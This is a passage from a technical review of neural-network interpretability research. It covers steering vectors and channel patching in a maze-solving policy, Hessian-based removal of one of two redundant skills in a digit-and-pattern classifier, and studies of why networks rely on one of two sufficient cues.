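### Two steering vectors

The team's other method was activation addition. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. The result, which they call the cheese vector, has one number for each of the 32,768 activations in the layer. They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the mouse took.

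When the mouse is at the starting square, subtracting the vector is guaranteed to produce exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, just as patching the whole layer would. The experiment becomes informative once the mouse moves, because the same vector is then subtracted from different activations. Over 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. The team reported online that the median probability fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

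Adding the vector did nothing. Subtracting it lowered the probability from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of about 4.9 in log-odds. If adding it had raised the log-odds by the same amount, the probability would have risen from 0.81 to more than 0.99. So the response to cheese isn't additive over this range. The researchers explain this by saying that the vector means "there is cheese at this position", so subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it repeats what the network has already detected.

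Tests across mazes support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. If the vector represented a general drive to seek cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. The explanation is incomplete, though, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector affected the mouse's behaviour differently from removing the cheese.

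To make the second vector, Mini and colleagues edited a maze so that a path reached the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but its appendix gives this order.) Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, an effect they plot without stating its size. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Unlike the cheese vector, the top-right vector often worked in other mazes without any matching of positions.

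Finally, they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. In the example they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner, so each edit had its usual effect. This surprised them because they had expected the edits to interfere. The result is encouraging for the idea of separate parts, but it's only weak evidence of additivity. At a decision square both edits favour the same path, and once one has made that path nearly certain, the other can change little. A proper test would compute the interaction in logits over many mazes, which the paper doesn't do.

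### Do channels 42 and 88 work under different conditions?

The network has 11 channels for the position of one piece of cheese. In an online discussion of the results, a member of the team, apparently Peli Grietzer, suggested that channels such as 42 and 88 each start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese, but under slightly different conditions, so the channels are not mere copies. If so, the maze network would contain something close to conditional sub-predictions, with several components each supplying evidence for the same action when its own condition holds.

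Some observations suggest this. The team reported that a spike in channel 88 steers the mouse much as a spike in channel 55 does, whereas a spike in channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, possibly near the top-right corner. An attribution method also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. Mini and colleagues' subset of seven "effective" channels for steering includes 88 but not 42.

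These results don't identify the conditions. The team said at the time that it didn't understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels. The observations also fit a simpler account, in which a single cheese-seeking computation uses all 11 channels and gives channel 42 a low weight. A spike in channel 42 would then succeed only where the mouse was already inclined to go, such as the region near the corner.

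Paired patching could decide between these accounts. Let L be the logit for the step towards the cheese minus the logit for the step towards the corner. The base run uses a maze with cheese, and the source run uses the same maze and mouse position without the cheese. The experimenter patches channel 42 alone, channel 88 alone and both together, in mazes where the cheese is near the corner and in mazes where it is far away. Because the other nine channels might compensate, the experimenter should replace their activations with those from the source run in every run, including the comparison run. The table shows invented values for the drop in L.

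| Organisation | Cheese | 42 patched | 88 patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditional computations | Near corner | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Far from corner | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One computation, unequal weights | Near corner | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| | Far from corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Interchangeable copies | Near corner | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | Far from corner | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The suggestion, which may be Grietzer's, predicts the crossed pattern in the top two rows, where each channel matters where the other doesn't. Real data would have small numbers in place of the zeros. Distance from the corner might also be the wrong condition to vary, so failing to find the pattern would not rule out the suggestion.

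Even the crossed pattern would show only that the two channels are active or influential under different conditions. Both might still feed a single cheese-seeking computation later in the network. Showing two computations would also require finding two components in later layers. Disabling one should cancel the effect of patching channel 42 but leave the effect of patching channel 88 intact, and disabling the other should do the reverse. The paper reports neither this experiment nor a test for the crossed pattern. Its quantitative tests change either one channel or at least seven at once.

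### Several goals or one policy?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several context-dependent goals and that its representations of them are redundant and distributed. They argue that the mouse's choice is not random, because features of the maze predict it, and that the cheese-tracking channels and the two vectors show some of these goals inside the network.

A simpler reading is that the network has a single policy, which would favour the corner by default and favour the cheese more the closer the cheese is. The behavioural statistics cannot rule this out. The regression that predicts the mouse's choice is also a single formula, with three distances and no switch between goals.

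The patching results are also less decisive than they look. A reader of the team's online account objected that channel 55 may just encode where the cheese is, in which case editing it changes the network's information, not its goals. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of such mechanical steps, and that a set of connections that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is counts as one. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides accept that the channels encode a position and that later layers steer the mouse towards it.

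If cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are separate components, an experimenter should be able to remove either one and keep the other. When the cheese vector is subtracted, the mouse stops pursuing the cheese but still finds its way to the corner. The single policy would produce the same result, because a mouse that can't see any cheese would go to the corner by default. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would need to remove the attraction of the corner and leave the pursuit of cheese intact. Subtracting the top-right vector was the natural way to try this, but it did not have that effect. Mini and colleagues also did not identify any channels that represent the corner. Their experiments give good evidence for a component that carries the cheese's position, but much weaker evidence for a second goal alongside it.

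### Shared channels in later experiments

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, which determined whether the path to the cheese led up or right, and looked for the channels whose activations changed most. Several of these channels represented directions. Channel 121 has high values when the mouse should go up, and channel 73 when it should go right.

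One experiment tested whether channel 121 affects the mouse's behaviour by setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40% with the channel intact. In 16% of the mazes it found the cheese only with the channel disabled, and in 4% only with the channel intact. Zero is a reasonable replacement value because channel 121 is often close to zero.

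The author hypothesizes that many components each push for one action and that the last layers add up these pushes. That resembles separate predictions combined late, but the parts correspond to directions rather than cues. The author looked at decision squares where channel 73 was highly active. When the cheese was in its training region, it lay to the right in 98% of cases. When the cheese was outside that region, it lay to the right in only 33% of cases, and the corner did in 67%. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both situations. So a single channel represents "right" for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. However separate the two attractions are halfway through the network, they share at least some channels by the last convolutional layer, and disabling one of these channels would weaken both.

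A later master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, looked for separate channels in a game with more objects to pursue. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network. In the first layer, the researchers found individual channels that identified the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90% accuracy. In later layers, they found mostly channels shared between objects. They put each of the four objects at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached. The channels' average activations rose and fell in nearly the same way for all four objects, with correlations of 0.96 in the third layer and 0.93 in the fourth. The level of activation was different for each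 object.

The activation level seemed to encode the object's identity, so the researchers tried shifting it. In a maze without locks, the unmodified agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time. Shifts in that layer made it go for the red key first at most 52% of the time. Steering vectors of the kind Mini and colleagues used worked far less well in this network. Because the shifts push activations outside their usual range, the researchers put more weight on a gentler test. They set activations to zero, a normal value, in the regions around all but one of the objects, and the agent went to the remaining object every time.

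The thesis suggests that a network with several targets may reuse channels where a network with one target has dedicated ones. But the number of targets may not explain the difference, because the thesis's network was also smaller and had a different task, and most of the results came from a single point in its training. The thesis does show that separate detectors for different objects in an early layer can feed into later layers that use the same channels for all the objects.

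## Can one classifier learn two independent ways to read the same image?

In the mazes, the cheese and the corner often lie in different directions, so the mouse's behaviour shows which one attracts it more. The wheels and windows of a car never disagree in this way, because both indicate "car" and either may be enough. Vaintrob and Rimsky (2023), in *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, built a small, controlled version of this situation. They wanted to know whether a convolutional network would learn two sufficient cues, and whether they could then remove one skill and keep the other. (Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery.)

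### A digit and a pattern in every image

The first cue was a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images. Vaintrob and Rimsky made the second cue by generating random 6 × 6 grids of on and off squares, giving each a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarging it to the size of a digit image. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label, so an image labelled 3 blended a handwritten 3 with one of the patterns for 3.

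Within each label, any digit can appear with any pattern, so the cues are conditionally independent and adding their log-odds is the correct way to combine them. A network that has learned the shape of a 3 can recognise it in new handwriting, but because the patterns are labelled at random, the network can only memorise each pattern's label. The pattern skill therefore could not transfer to new patterns, even if an experimenter isolated it cleanly.

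After training only on mixtures, the network correctly classified about 95% of mixtures, more than 50% of plain digits and more than 50% of plain patterns. Guessing would give 10%. A template that needs both cues would fail on both plain sets, and a network with one dominant cue would fail on one of them. The result is good evidence against both of these explanations, but it is consistent with either separate sub-predictions or shared features.

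It is less clear that the two skills explain the whole 95%. Suppose that each skill either recognises an image with certainty or guesses at random, and that the two fail independently. If each skill were right 50% of the time, the two together would be right 72% of the time, and reaching 95% would require 79% from each. Some of the accuracy on mixtures may therefore come from features that need both cues. But the plain accuracies may understate the skills, because the plain images were unfamiliar to the network. Averaging halves the contrast of the digit and the pattern, so a plain digit has twice the contrast of any digit in the training images. Real classifiers also have partial evidence, which can make a combination more accurate than this simple model predicts.

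For the removal experiments, Vaintrob and Rimsky used a modified network with extra pretraining, which gave it high accuracy on plain digits, plain patterns and mixtures. They report that the original network behaved similarly in some quick checks.

### The weight changes that hurt most

Their method changes the network's weights, whereas patching changes its activations. It starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one image, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and log 10 ≈ 2.30 if the network gives all ten labels equal probability. The loss for a dataset is the average over its images, so the same weights have one loss on digits, one on patterns and one on mixtures.

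Near a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, and the effect of a small weight change Δθ depends on how sharply the loss curves:

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each weight. An eigenvector of H is a direction v for which Hv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, moving the weights a distance t along v raises the loss by ½λt². The top eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, are therefore the directions in which a small weight change raises the loss on that dataset the most.

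Most other directions are nearly flat. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023), a follow-up on the same experiment, estimates that roughly 100 directions matter for each skill. Its networks mostly used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU.

### Removing patterns and keeping digits

To remove the pattern skill, the experimenter takes a top eigenvector v of the Hessian for plain patterns. The experimenter also collects the top eigenvectors for plain digits and writes them as the rows of a matrix V. The weight change is

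Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and t sets the size of the change. Multiplying v by V measures how far v points along each of the digit directions. Multiplying the result by Vᵀ reassembles the part of v that lies in those directions. Subtracting that part leaves a direction that still damages patterns but should barely affect digits. To remove digits and keep patterns, the experimenter swaps the two datasets.

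In a hypothetical network with three weights, a, b and c are the changes to the weights. The loss on digits rises by 5a², the loss on patterns rises by 5(0.6a + 0.8b)², and c affects neither. The top eigenvector is (1, 0, 0) for digits and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for patterns. Their overlap is 0.6, so the method subtracts (0.6, 0, 0) from v and moves the weights along (0, 0.8, 0).

| Weight change | Rise in pattern loss | Rise in digit loss |
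|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), straight along v | 5 | 1.8 |
| (0, 0.8, 0), after the subtraction | 2.05 | 0 |
| (0, 1.25, 0), further in the same direction | 5 | 0 |

Doing the same damage to patterns while protecting the digits requires a longer move, 1.25 instead of 1. The move gets longer as the two directions overlap more. With v = (0.995, 0.1, 0), it would have to be 10 long, probably far outside the region where the quadratic formula holds. If both skills depended on exactly the same direction, the subtraction would leave no direction to move in.

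### Silenced or broken?

The method worked whichever skill Vaintrob and Rimsky removed. As they increased t, the loss on the dataset they wanted to keep stayed almost flat while the loss on the other rose, and the accuracy curves mirrored this. The loss on mixtures also rose, but only to about a tenth of the loss for the removed skill.

The researchers had expected to find a way of removing one redundant skill without increasing the loss, so the rise in loss on mixtures surprised them. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* explains it with a simple model. Each skill recognises 90% of images with certainty and guesses on the rest, and the hard images for one skill are independent of the hard images for the other. Each skill alone has a loss of 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23. When both work, only 1% of mixtures are hard for both, and the loss is 0.023. The lower row of the table follows from the same assumptions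 if the removed skill contributes nothing.

| | Plain digits | Plain patterns | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills intact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Pattern skill silenced | 0.23 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

The model reproduces the factor of ten, but it also predicts that mixtures should end up with the same loss as plain digits. In the published curves, the loss on mixtures lies between the losses for the retained and removed skills. One possible reason is that the weight change damages the pattern skill without switching it off, so that it now contributes evidence for wrong labels. Another is that the digit is harder to read in a mixture, where it has half the contrast and a pattern on top of it.

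Testing the network on mismatched images could distinguish between these explanations. If the pattern skill is inactive, a handwritten 3 should produce the same logits whether the pattern beneath it belongs to 3 or to 7. Vaintrob and Rimsky don't report this test. Without it, their experiment meets only half of the standard for separability, because the digit skill still works after the removal but the pattern may still affect the result.

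### Why training finds both skills

The follow-up describes the loss on mixtures as a basin with a sloping canyon for each skill. A formula with invented numbers has the same shape. Let a be the damage to the pattern skill and b the damage to the digit skill:

L = a²b² + 0.1a² + 0.1b²

Close to the minimum, the first term is negligible and the loss rises equally in every direction. Further away, at a = 3, the coefficient of b² is 9.1 instead of 0.1. The pattern skill no longer works there, so any damage to the digit skill raises the loss sharply. The loss surface there is a canyon with steep walls and a floor that slopes down towards the point where both skills work.

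The round bowl explains why the Hessian for mixtures alone wouldn't reveal the two skills. In the real network, the directions that removed a skill had curvature in the range of that Hessian's ten or so largest eigenvalues. But they were not eigenvectors of it, so Vaintrob and Rimsky needed the plain datasets to find them.

The slope helps explain why the network learned a second skill when one would have been enough. If the canyon floors were flat, training could stop once the network had one skill, but on a slope it continues towards the other. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* adds that small, separately useful pieces are easier to find than one large solution. Guessing 20 on-off settings together means searching about a million combinations, while guessing them as two separate groups of 10 means searching about 2,000. Training doesn't guess in this way, so the comparison is only suggestive.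 In the experiment, the network learned digits and patterns at comparable rates. The argument applies to cues of similar difficulty, and many networks learn only one cue when the other is harder.

### How independent are the two skills?

Vaintrob and Rimsky say they verified that the two circuits are independent, at least for their top components. The extra training on plain images weakens this claim, because it rewarded the network for reading each cue without the other. This encouraged the behaviour that the experiment was meant to test, though it didn't force the network to use different weights for the two skills. Fully repeating the removal on the network trained only on mixtures would have been more informative than the quick checks.

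Even removing one skill perfectly would not show that the two skills use different channels. The earlier pair of channels that mix two cues could carry 2d + p and d + 2p, where d is the digit evidence and p is the pattern evidence. The loss on plain digits depends only on the two weights that multiply d, and the loss on plain patterns depends only on the two that multiply p. Setting the d weights to zero therefore removes the digit skill completely and leaves the pattern skill untouched, even though both skills used both channels. The Hessian method would correctly identify the skills as independent in the weights, but patching whole channels would show them as mixed.

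The two sets of eigenvectors could also have little overlap simply because the network has so many weights. In a network with 10,000 weights, a random direction has on average only 1% of its squared length inside the space spanned by any given 100 perpendicular directions. A useful control would be to remove the ability to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and keep 5 to 9. If that worked just as cleanly, a clean removal would not be evidence for two different ways of reading an image. The post reports no such control.

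The check also covered only the top eigenvectors. The two skills could share many of the thousands of weaker directions it left out, without any one of them having a large effect.

Vaintrob and Rimsky promised that a later post would give a mathematical account of independence and details of an unsupervised method that needs no plain datasets. They call the method sphere search. It uses a second network to push the weights out of the minimum until one module breaks while the others stay intact. They demonstrated it on *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face, where 50 + 20 = 11 if the clock has 59 hours. In their pictures, all the modules were intact after 10 units of displacement, and one had broken after 15. For the digits and patterns, one version of the method could find one skill when given the other, though it worked less well than the fully supervised method. They describe the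 unsupervised results on the digit-and-pattern network as promising but not definitive.

Neither promised explanation seems to have appeared. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* came with code for its experiments, but it deals with the shape of the loss and the order of learning. Readers of the original post asked when the next part was due and whether the sphere search had been published, but neither question had a reply by December 2025.

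Other researchers have since developed ways to find components in the weights without a separate dataset for each skill. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for a set of weight directions such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input. *Interpreting LM parameters* breaks down the weights of language models. These methods could in principle find digit and pattern components from mixtures alone, but their results so far don't settle whether this network has them.

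Vaintrob returned to the digit experiment in his essay *Logits, log-odds, and loss for parallel circuits* (2025), citing it as an example of parallel circuits whose logits add up. He says that patching suggests the same for noses and ears in simple convolutional networks, but warns that this is not a theorem and breaks down once the model or its features become at all complicated. The digit experiment provides little evidence about addition, because losses and accuracies on three datasets aren't enough to calculate the interaction between the two cues. Measuring it would take four images: a mixture, the digit blended with a blank, the pattern blended with a blank, and the blank alone. Using blends throughout would keep the contrast of each cue the same.

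### Modules that vote

Vaintrob and Rimsky present their work as a search, in an ordinary network, for the kind of modules that other researchers had produced by changing the training. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, had introduced *brain-inspired modular training*, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. The training minimises

prediction loss + λ · Σ d|w|

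where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version also includes a term for the biases.) From time to time, the procedure also swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the connections. Unneeded weights shrink towards zero, and neurons that work together end up close to one another, so the modules become visible in a drawing of the network.

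A small fully connected network learned addition on a 59-hour clock with 100% accuracy, using three parallel modules. Disabling one module at a time reduced accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%. These large drops show that the modules supply different pieces of evidence and that no two are enough on their own. Liu and colleagues compare this arrangement to majority voting, but if each module could find the right answer alone, removing one would leave two that agreed, and accuracy would stay at 100%.

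The geometry of the modules suggests why combining them helps. Liu and colleagues found that two of the modules arrange the 59 numbers in a circle. As a simplified model, suppose that a module's support for an answer is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the correct one. If the numbers run round the circle in order, the correct answer gets 1.000 and the next number gets 0.994, so a tiny error could reverse their ranking. A second module that places consecutive numbers ten positions apart would give the correct answer 1.000 and the next number only 0.484. Adding the two modules' support raises the margin between these answers from 0.006 to 0.52.

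*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) revises the account of what such modules compute. It argues that apparently different networks all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, with the modules as parts of one algorithm. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14, though neither does so alone.

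That makes modular addition a poor comparison for the digits and patterns, where either cue is enough. Vaintrob and Rimsky expected that breaking one module in a network like Liu and colleagues' would make it solve the task another way. But in the addition network, the remaining modules mostly gave wrong answers. The unsupervised method may likewise have separated the parts of one solution rather than finding two complete ones.

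We also learn little from the modular networks about what ordinary training produces. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because ordinary networks didn't have such clear modules. They showed that modular solutions exist and can be accurate. Even with the penalty, a network shares features when sharing helps with the task. When they trained one to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², it computed each square once and reused it.

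Accuracy on MNIST was 98.0% with the method and 98.5% without it. But the network was fully connected, not convolutional, and each image contained only a digit. The experiment did not include a search for modules that read different cues.

### Two images in one network

A convolutional network can hold several complete classifiers at once. In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (2020), Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues trained *multi-input multi-output* networks, which take two or more images at once and have a separate output for each. During training the images are unrelated, and each output must give the label of its own image. After training, the researchers fed the same image into every input and averaged the predictions. With three inputs, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 96.4%, compared with 96.0% for a standard network.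 On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 79.8%. The extra inputs and outputs increased the number of weights by only 0.03%.

To find out whether the classifiers were separate inside the network, Havasi and colleagues measured the *conditional variance* of each activation before its non-linearity. With two images x₁ and x₂, the dependence of an activation a on the first image is

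average over x₂ of [variance of a as x₁ varies]

The experimenter keeps the second image fixed, runs the network with many different first images, and records how much the activation varies, then repeats this for other second images. This measures how much the activation depends on the first image, x₁. Swapping the roles of the two images measures how much it depends on x₂. An activation equal to 3x₁ would have a large value for x₁ and zero for x₂, whereas x₁ + x₂ would have similar values for both. This is the same logic as patching a component once with a change to the cue it should depend on and once with a change to the other cue.

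In a network with 8,190 of these activations, nearly every one varied with a single image and hardly at all with the others. This is much more direct evidence of separation than Vaintrob and Rimsky's loss curves, because it covers individual activations throughout the network.

Havasi and colleagues also gave a network one image and several outputs. The outputs made nearly identical predictions, so extra outputs alone don't produce separate classifiers. The classifiers separate because the images are unrelated, so features of one image don't help label another. The network also needs enough capacity, and ResNet-50 didn't have enough for two independent classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Havasi and colleagues got better results by making the two training images identical 60% of the time, which let the classifiers share features. The classifiers shared more features when the images were identical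 more often.

In the digit-and-pattern network, the two cues always have the same label and there is only one output. A channel that responds both to a handwritten 3 and to the patterns for 3 would be useful there, but in a network with unrelated images it would mix up the outputs. So Havasi and colleagues' result shows that a convolutional network can contain separate classifiers, but it gives no reason to expect them when the cues agree. If anything, the sharing they found with identical images suggests that the classifiers would not be separate.

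Their measurement would be easy to apply to the digits and patterns. The experimenter would keep the digit fixed and vary the pattern, including patterns with the wrong label, and then do the reverse. The digit and the pattern occupy the same pixels, so first-layer filters will usually respond to both. Any separation is therefore more likely to appear in the channels of later layers or in directions that combine several channels.

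## Why do some networks rely on only one of two sufficient cues?

The network trained on blended digits and patterns learned to use both, although either one was enough to predict the label. Other networks trained with two sufficient cues learn mainly one. The difference seems to depend on how easily training finds each cue and on how many images the network still gets wrong after learning the easier one. Some of the disagreement between results also comes from how experimenters measure what a network has learned.

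### Colour over shape, shape over texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of single objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They could pair these properties, for example by making every triangle red and every trapezoid orange, so that shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly and texture was irrelevant. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 4,900 such images in seven classes.

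They then froze each network and trained a *decoder*, a linear classifier that predicts the object's shape, colour or texture from one layer's activations. The images used for the decoder combined these properties at random, so it couldn't work out the shape from the colour. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

When colour and shape both predicted the label, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, the decoder recovered shape better than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50. (Hermann and Lampinen plot these accuracies but don't list them.) More surprisingly, training sometimes removed information about the weaker cue, even though that cue predicted every label. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was less decodable than in an untrained network when it competed with colour,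 and so was texture when it competed with shape.

The order matched how well the decoder could recover each cue before any training. It recovered colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that networks tend to rely on the cue that is easiest to extract at the start. One ordering of three cues is weak evidence for this, but a more controlled experiment, without images, supports it. The input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue, while the hard cue depended on whether exactly one of two digits was a 1. A small fully connected network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue matched it 90% of the time. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*.

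### How training can stop at one cue

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation. Their *multi-view* theory starts from the fact that we can recognise a car by its headlights, its wheels or its windows, and that most photographs of cars show all of these. They prove their results for a simplified case with the following assumptions:

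- Each class has two features, and all features are at right angles to one another.
- Most images contain both features of their class at full strength. In a small share μ of images, one of the two is weak.
- Images also contain random noise and faint traces of other classes' features.
- The network has two layers, a smoothed version of ReLU and random initial weights. The number of classes is large.

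To see how the argument works, take a network that must tell cars from boats, and 100 training photographs of cars. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's own example, 80 show both features, here wheels and windows, 10 show only the wheels and 10 only the windows. For a filter with weights w that feeds the "car" logit, each patch x of a car photograph changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − p) · s(w · x) · x

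where p is the probability that the network gives to "car", and s is the slope of the activation function.

1. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every photograph. By chance, one filter responds more strongly to wheels than any filter does to windows. In the version of smoothed ReLU that Allen-Zhu and Li focus on, the slope for small inputs rises with the cube of the input, so a filter that responds twice as strongly grows eight times as fast. The wheel detector pulls ahead.
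2. Suppose the wheels now add 5 to the logit difference. In every photograph with wheels, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067. Added up over the 80 photographs that show both cues, it has fallen from 40 to about 0.5. These photographs still contain windows, but they no longer do much to train a window detector.
3. The 10 photographs with only windows still have their full influence, a total of 5. According to the theory, these are too few to teach the network about windows in general. It memorises each of them by its random noise instead.

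The network classifies every training image correctly but misclassifies new cars that show only their windows. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in the general case, a single network's error on new images is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks (an *ensemble*) reduces the error to at most 0.01μ, because networks with different starting weights learn different features. If each network has a one-half chance of missing the windows, the chance that ten networks all miss them is about one in a thousand.

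The argument depends heavily on the network memorising the leftover images. With enough photographs of cars that show only windows, the network would learn the windows too.

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran experiments on real photographs from CIFAR-100, where ten ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy and their ensemble reached 76.9%. Training the ten together as one large network gave 68.9%, so the ensemble's gain didn't come from size. A single network trained to imitate the ensemble's outputs reached 73.7%, which suggests that one network can learn more features than it does from the labels alone.

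These results fit the theory, but an ensemble could improve accuracy for other reasons. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the channels of a middle layer of an existing one. With only 8 of the 64 channels, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but an ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Small sets of channels therefore contain enough information to label images fairly accurately, though the experiment doesn't show which cues they contain. The closest evidence about cues is a set of heatmaps in which ten networks respond to different parts of the same cars. A more direct test would be to cover the wheels or the windows and measure how much each network's logits change.

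In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, the random starting weights determine which feature a network learns, whereas Hermann and Lampinen found that two architectures favoured the same feature. Both can be right if a large difference in difficulty, as between colour and texture, determines the outcome whatever the starting weights, while a small difference leaves it to chance. A fading gradient explains why the network fails to learn a cue, but not why the cue becomes less decodable than it was before training. Hermann and Lampinen don't identify what causes this decline.

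### Decodable, used and sufficient

Researchers often write that a network "learned" a cue, which can mean any of three things:

- The cue is *decodable* if a simple classifier can recover it from the activations.
- The network *uses* the cue if changing it changes the output.
- The cue is *sufficient* for the network if the network gives the right answer when no other cue is present.

The table shows four hypothetical networks that classify coloured digits. The colour cue c and the digit cue d are each +1 or −1, depending on the class the cue indicates, or 0 if the cue is absent. Each network chooses the class that matches the sign of its logit difference.

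| Logit difference | Digit decodable? | Digit used? | Digit sufficient? | Colour and digit conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5c + 2d | Yes | Yes | Yes | Colour wins |
| 5c + 2d if a colour is present, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Colour wins |
| 5c, with d in a channel that the last layer ignores | Yes | No | No | Colour wins |
| 5c, with d in no channel | No | No | No | Colour wins |

A common test is to give a network images on which the cues conflict. All four networks would get every such digit wrong, so the test can determine which cue is stronger but not whether the network has learned the other one. Decoding cannot distinguish the top three networks. Activation patching could identify the networks that use the digit, but determining whether the digit is sufficient would still require their outputs on images without colour.

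A cue can also be sufficient for learning the task without being sufficient for a particular trained network. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, split ImageNet photographs into bands of spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. Networks trained on any one band reached more than 60% accuracy, even on bands in which people can't recognise the picture. But when they trained a network on whole photographs and then tested it without the low frequencies, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, even though the fine detail remained. The network may still have used fine detail when the low frequencies were present, as in the second row of the table.

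### Retraining only the last layer

If a cue is decodable but little used, changing only the last layer's weights should make it useful. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on datasets with a *spurious correlation*, in which an irrelevant cue usually agrees with the label during training. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on images in which the irrelevant cue was no longer informative. They left the earlier layers unchanged.

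One dataset had five classes of handwritten digits, and each class usually appeared in its own colour. The table gives accuracy for the worst combination of class and colour. A network trained on data without this correlation scored 94.5%.

| Training images with the usual colour | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
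| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The 95% result indicates that the last convolutional layers carried nearly all the information needed to classify the digits, even though colour often overrode it. The 77.3% accuracy in the bottom row is harder to interpret. It is far above the 20% expected from guessing, but Hermann and Lampinen showed that even random weights preserve a good deal of information about an image, so some of the digit information may not come from training.

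Kirichenko and colleagues checked for a similar problem on another dataset. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and one of a harder pair of classes in its bottom half, such as a 7 or a 9. When the halves always agreed in training, the original network scored 0% on its worst group of mismatched images, but a new last layer could tell 7s from 9s with 99% accuracy. With a network trained only on the 0s and 1s, a new last layer reached 92.5%. So training on both halves taught the network something about 7s and 9s, but it accounts only for the gain from 92.5% to 99%. When the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, training on both halves gave no clear advantage over training on only the 0s and 1s.

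### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, the best-known dataset for these experiments, consists of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard version, bird and background match in 95% of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version in which they always matched, so that either cue was sufficient. A ResNet-50 trained on this version classified only 38.4% of birds correctly in its worst group, but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network had therefore learned to use the bird, and could usually classify it correctly without a land or water background.

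Both cues strongly influenced the output. A network trained to classify backgrounds, again on images where bird and background always agreed, had an accuracy of 36.1% in its worst group. On a mismatched image, any answer that is wrong for the bird is right for the background. If the two networks behaved alike, as their nearly identical training suggests, the output followed the background in most images of one mismatched group and the bird in most images of the other.

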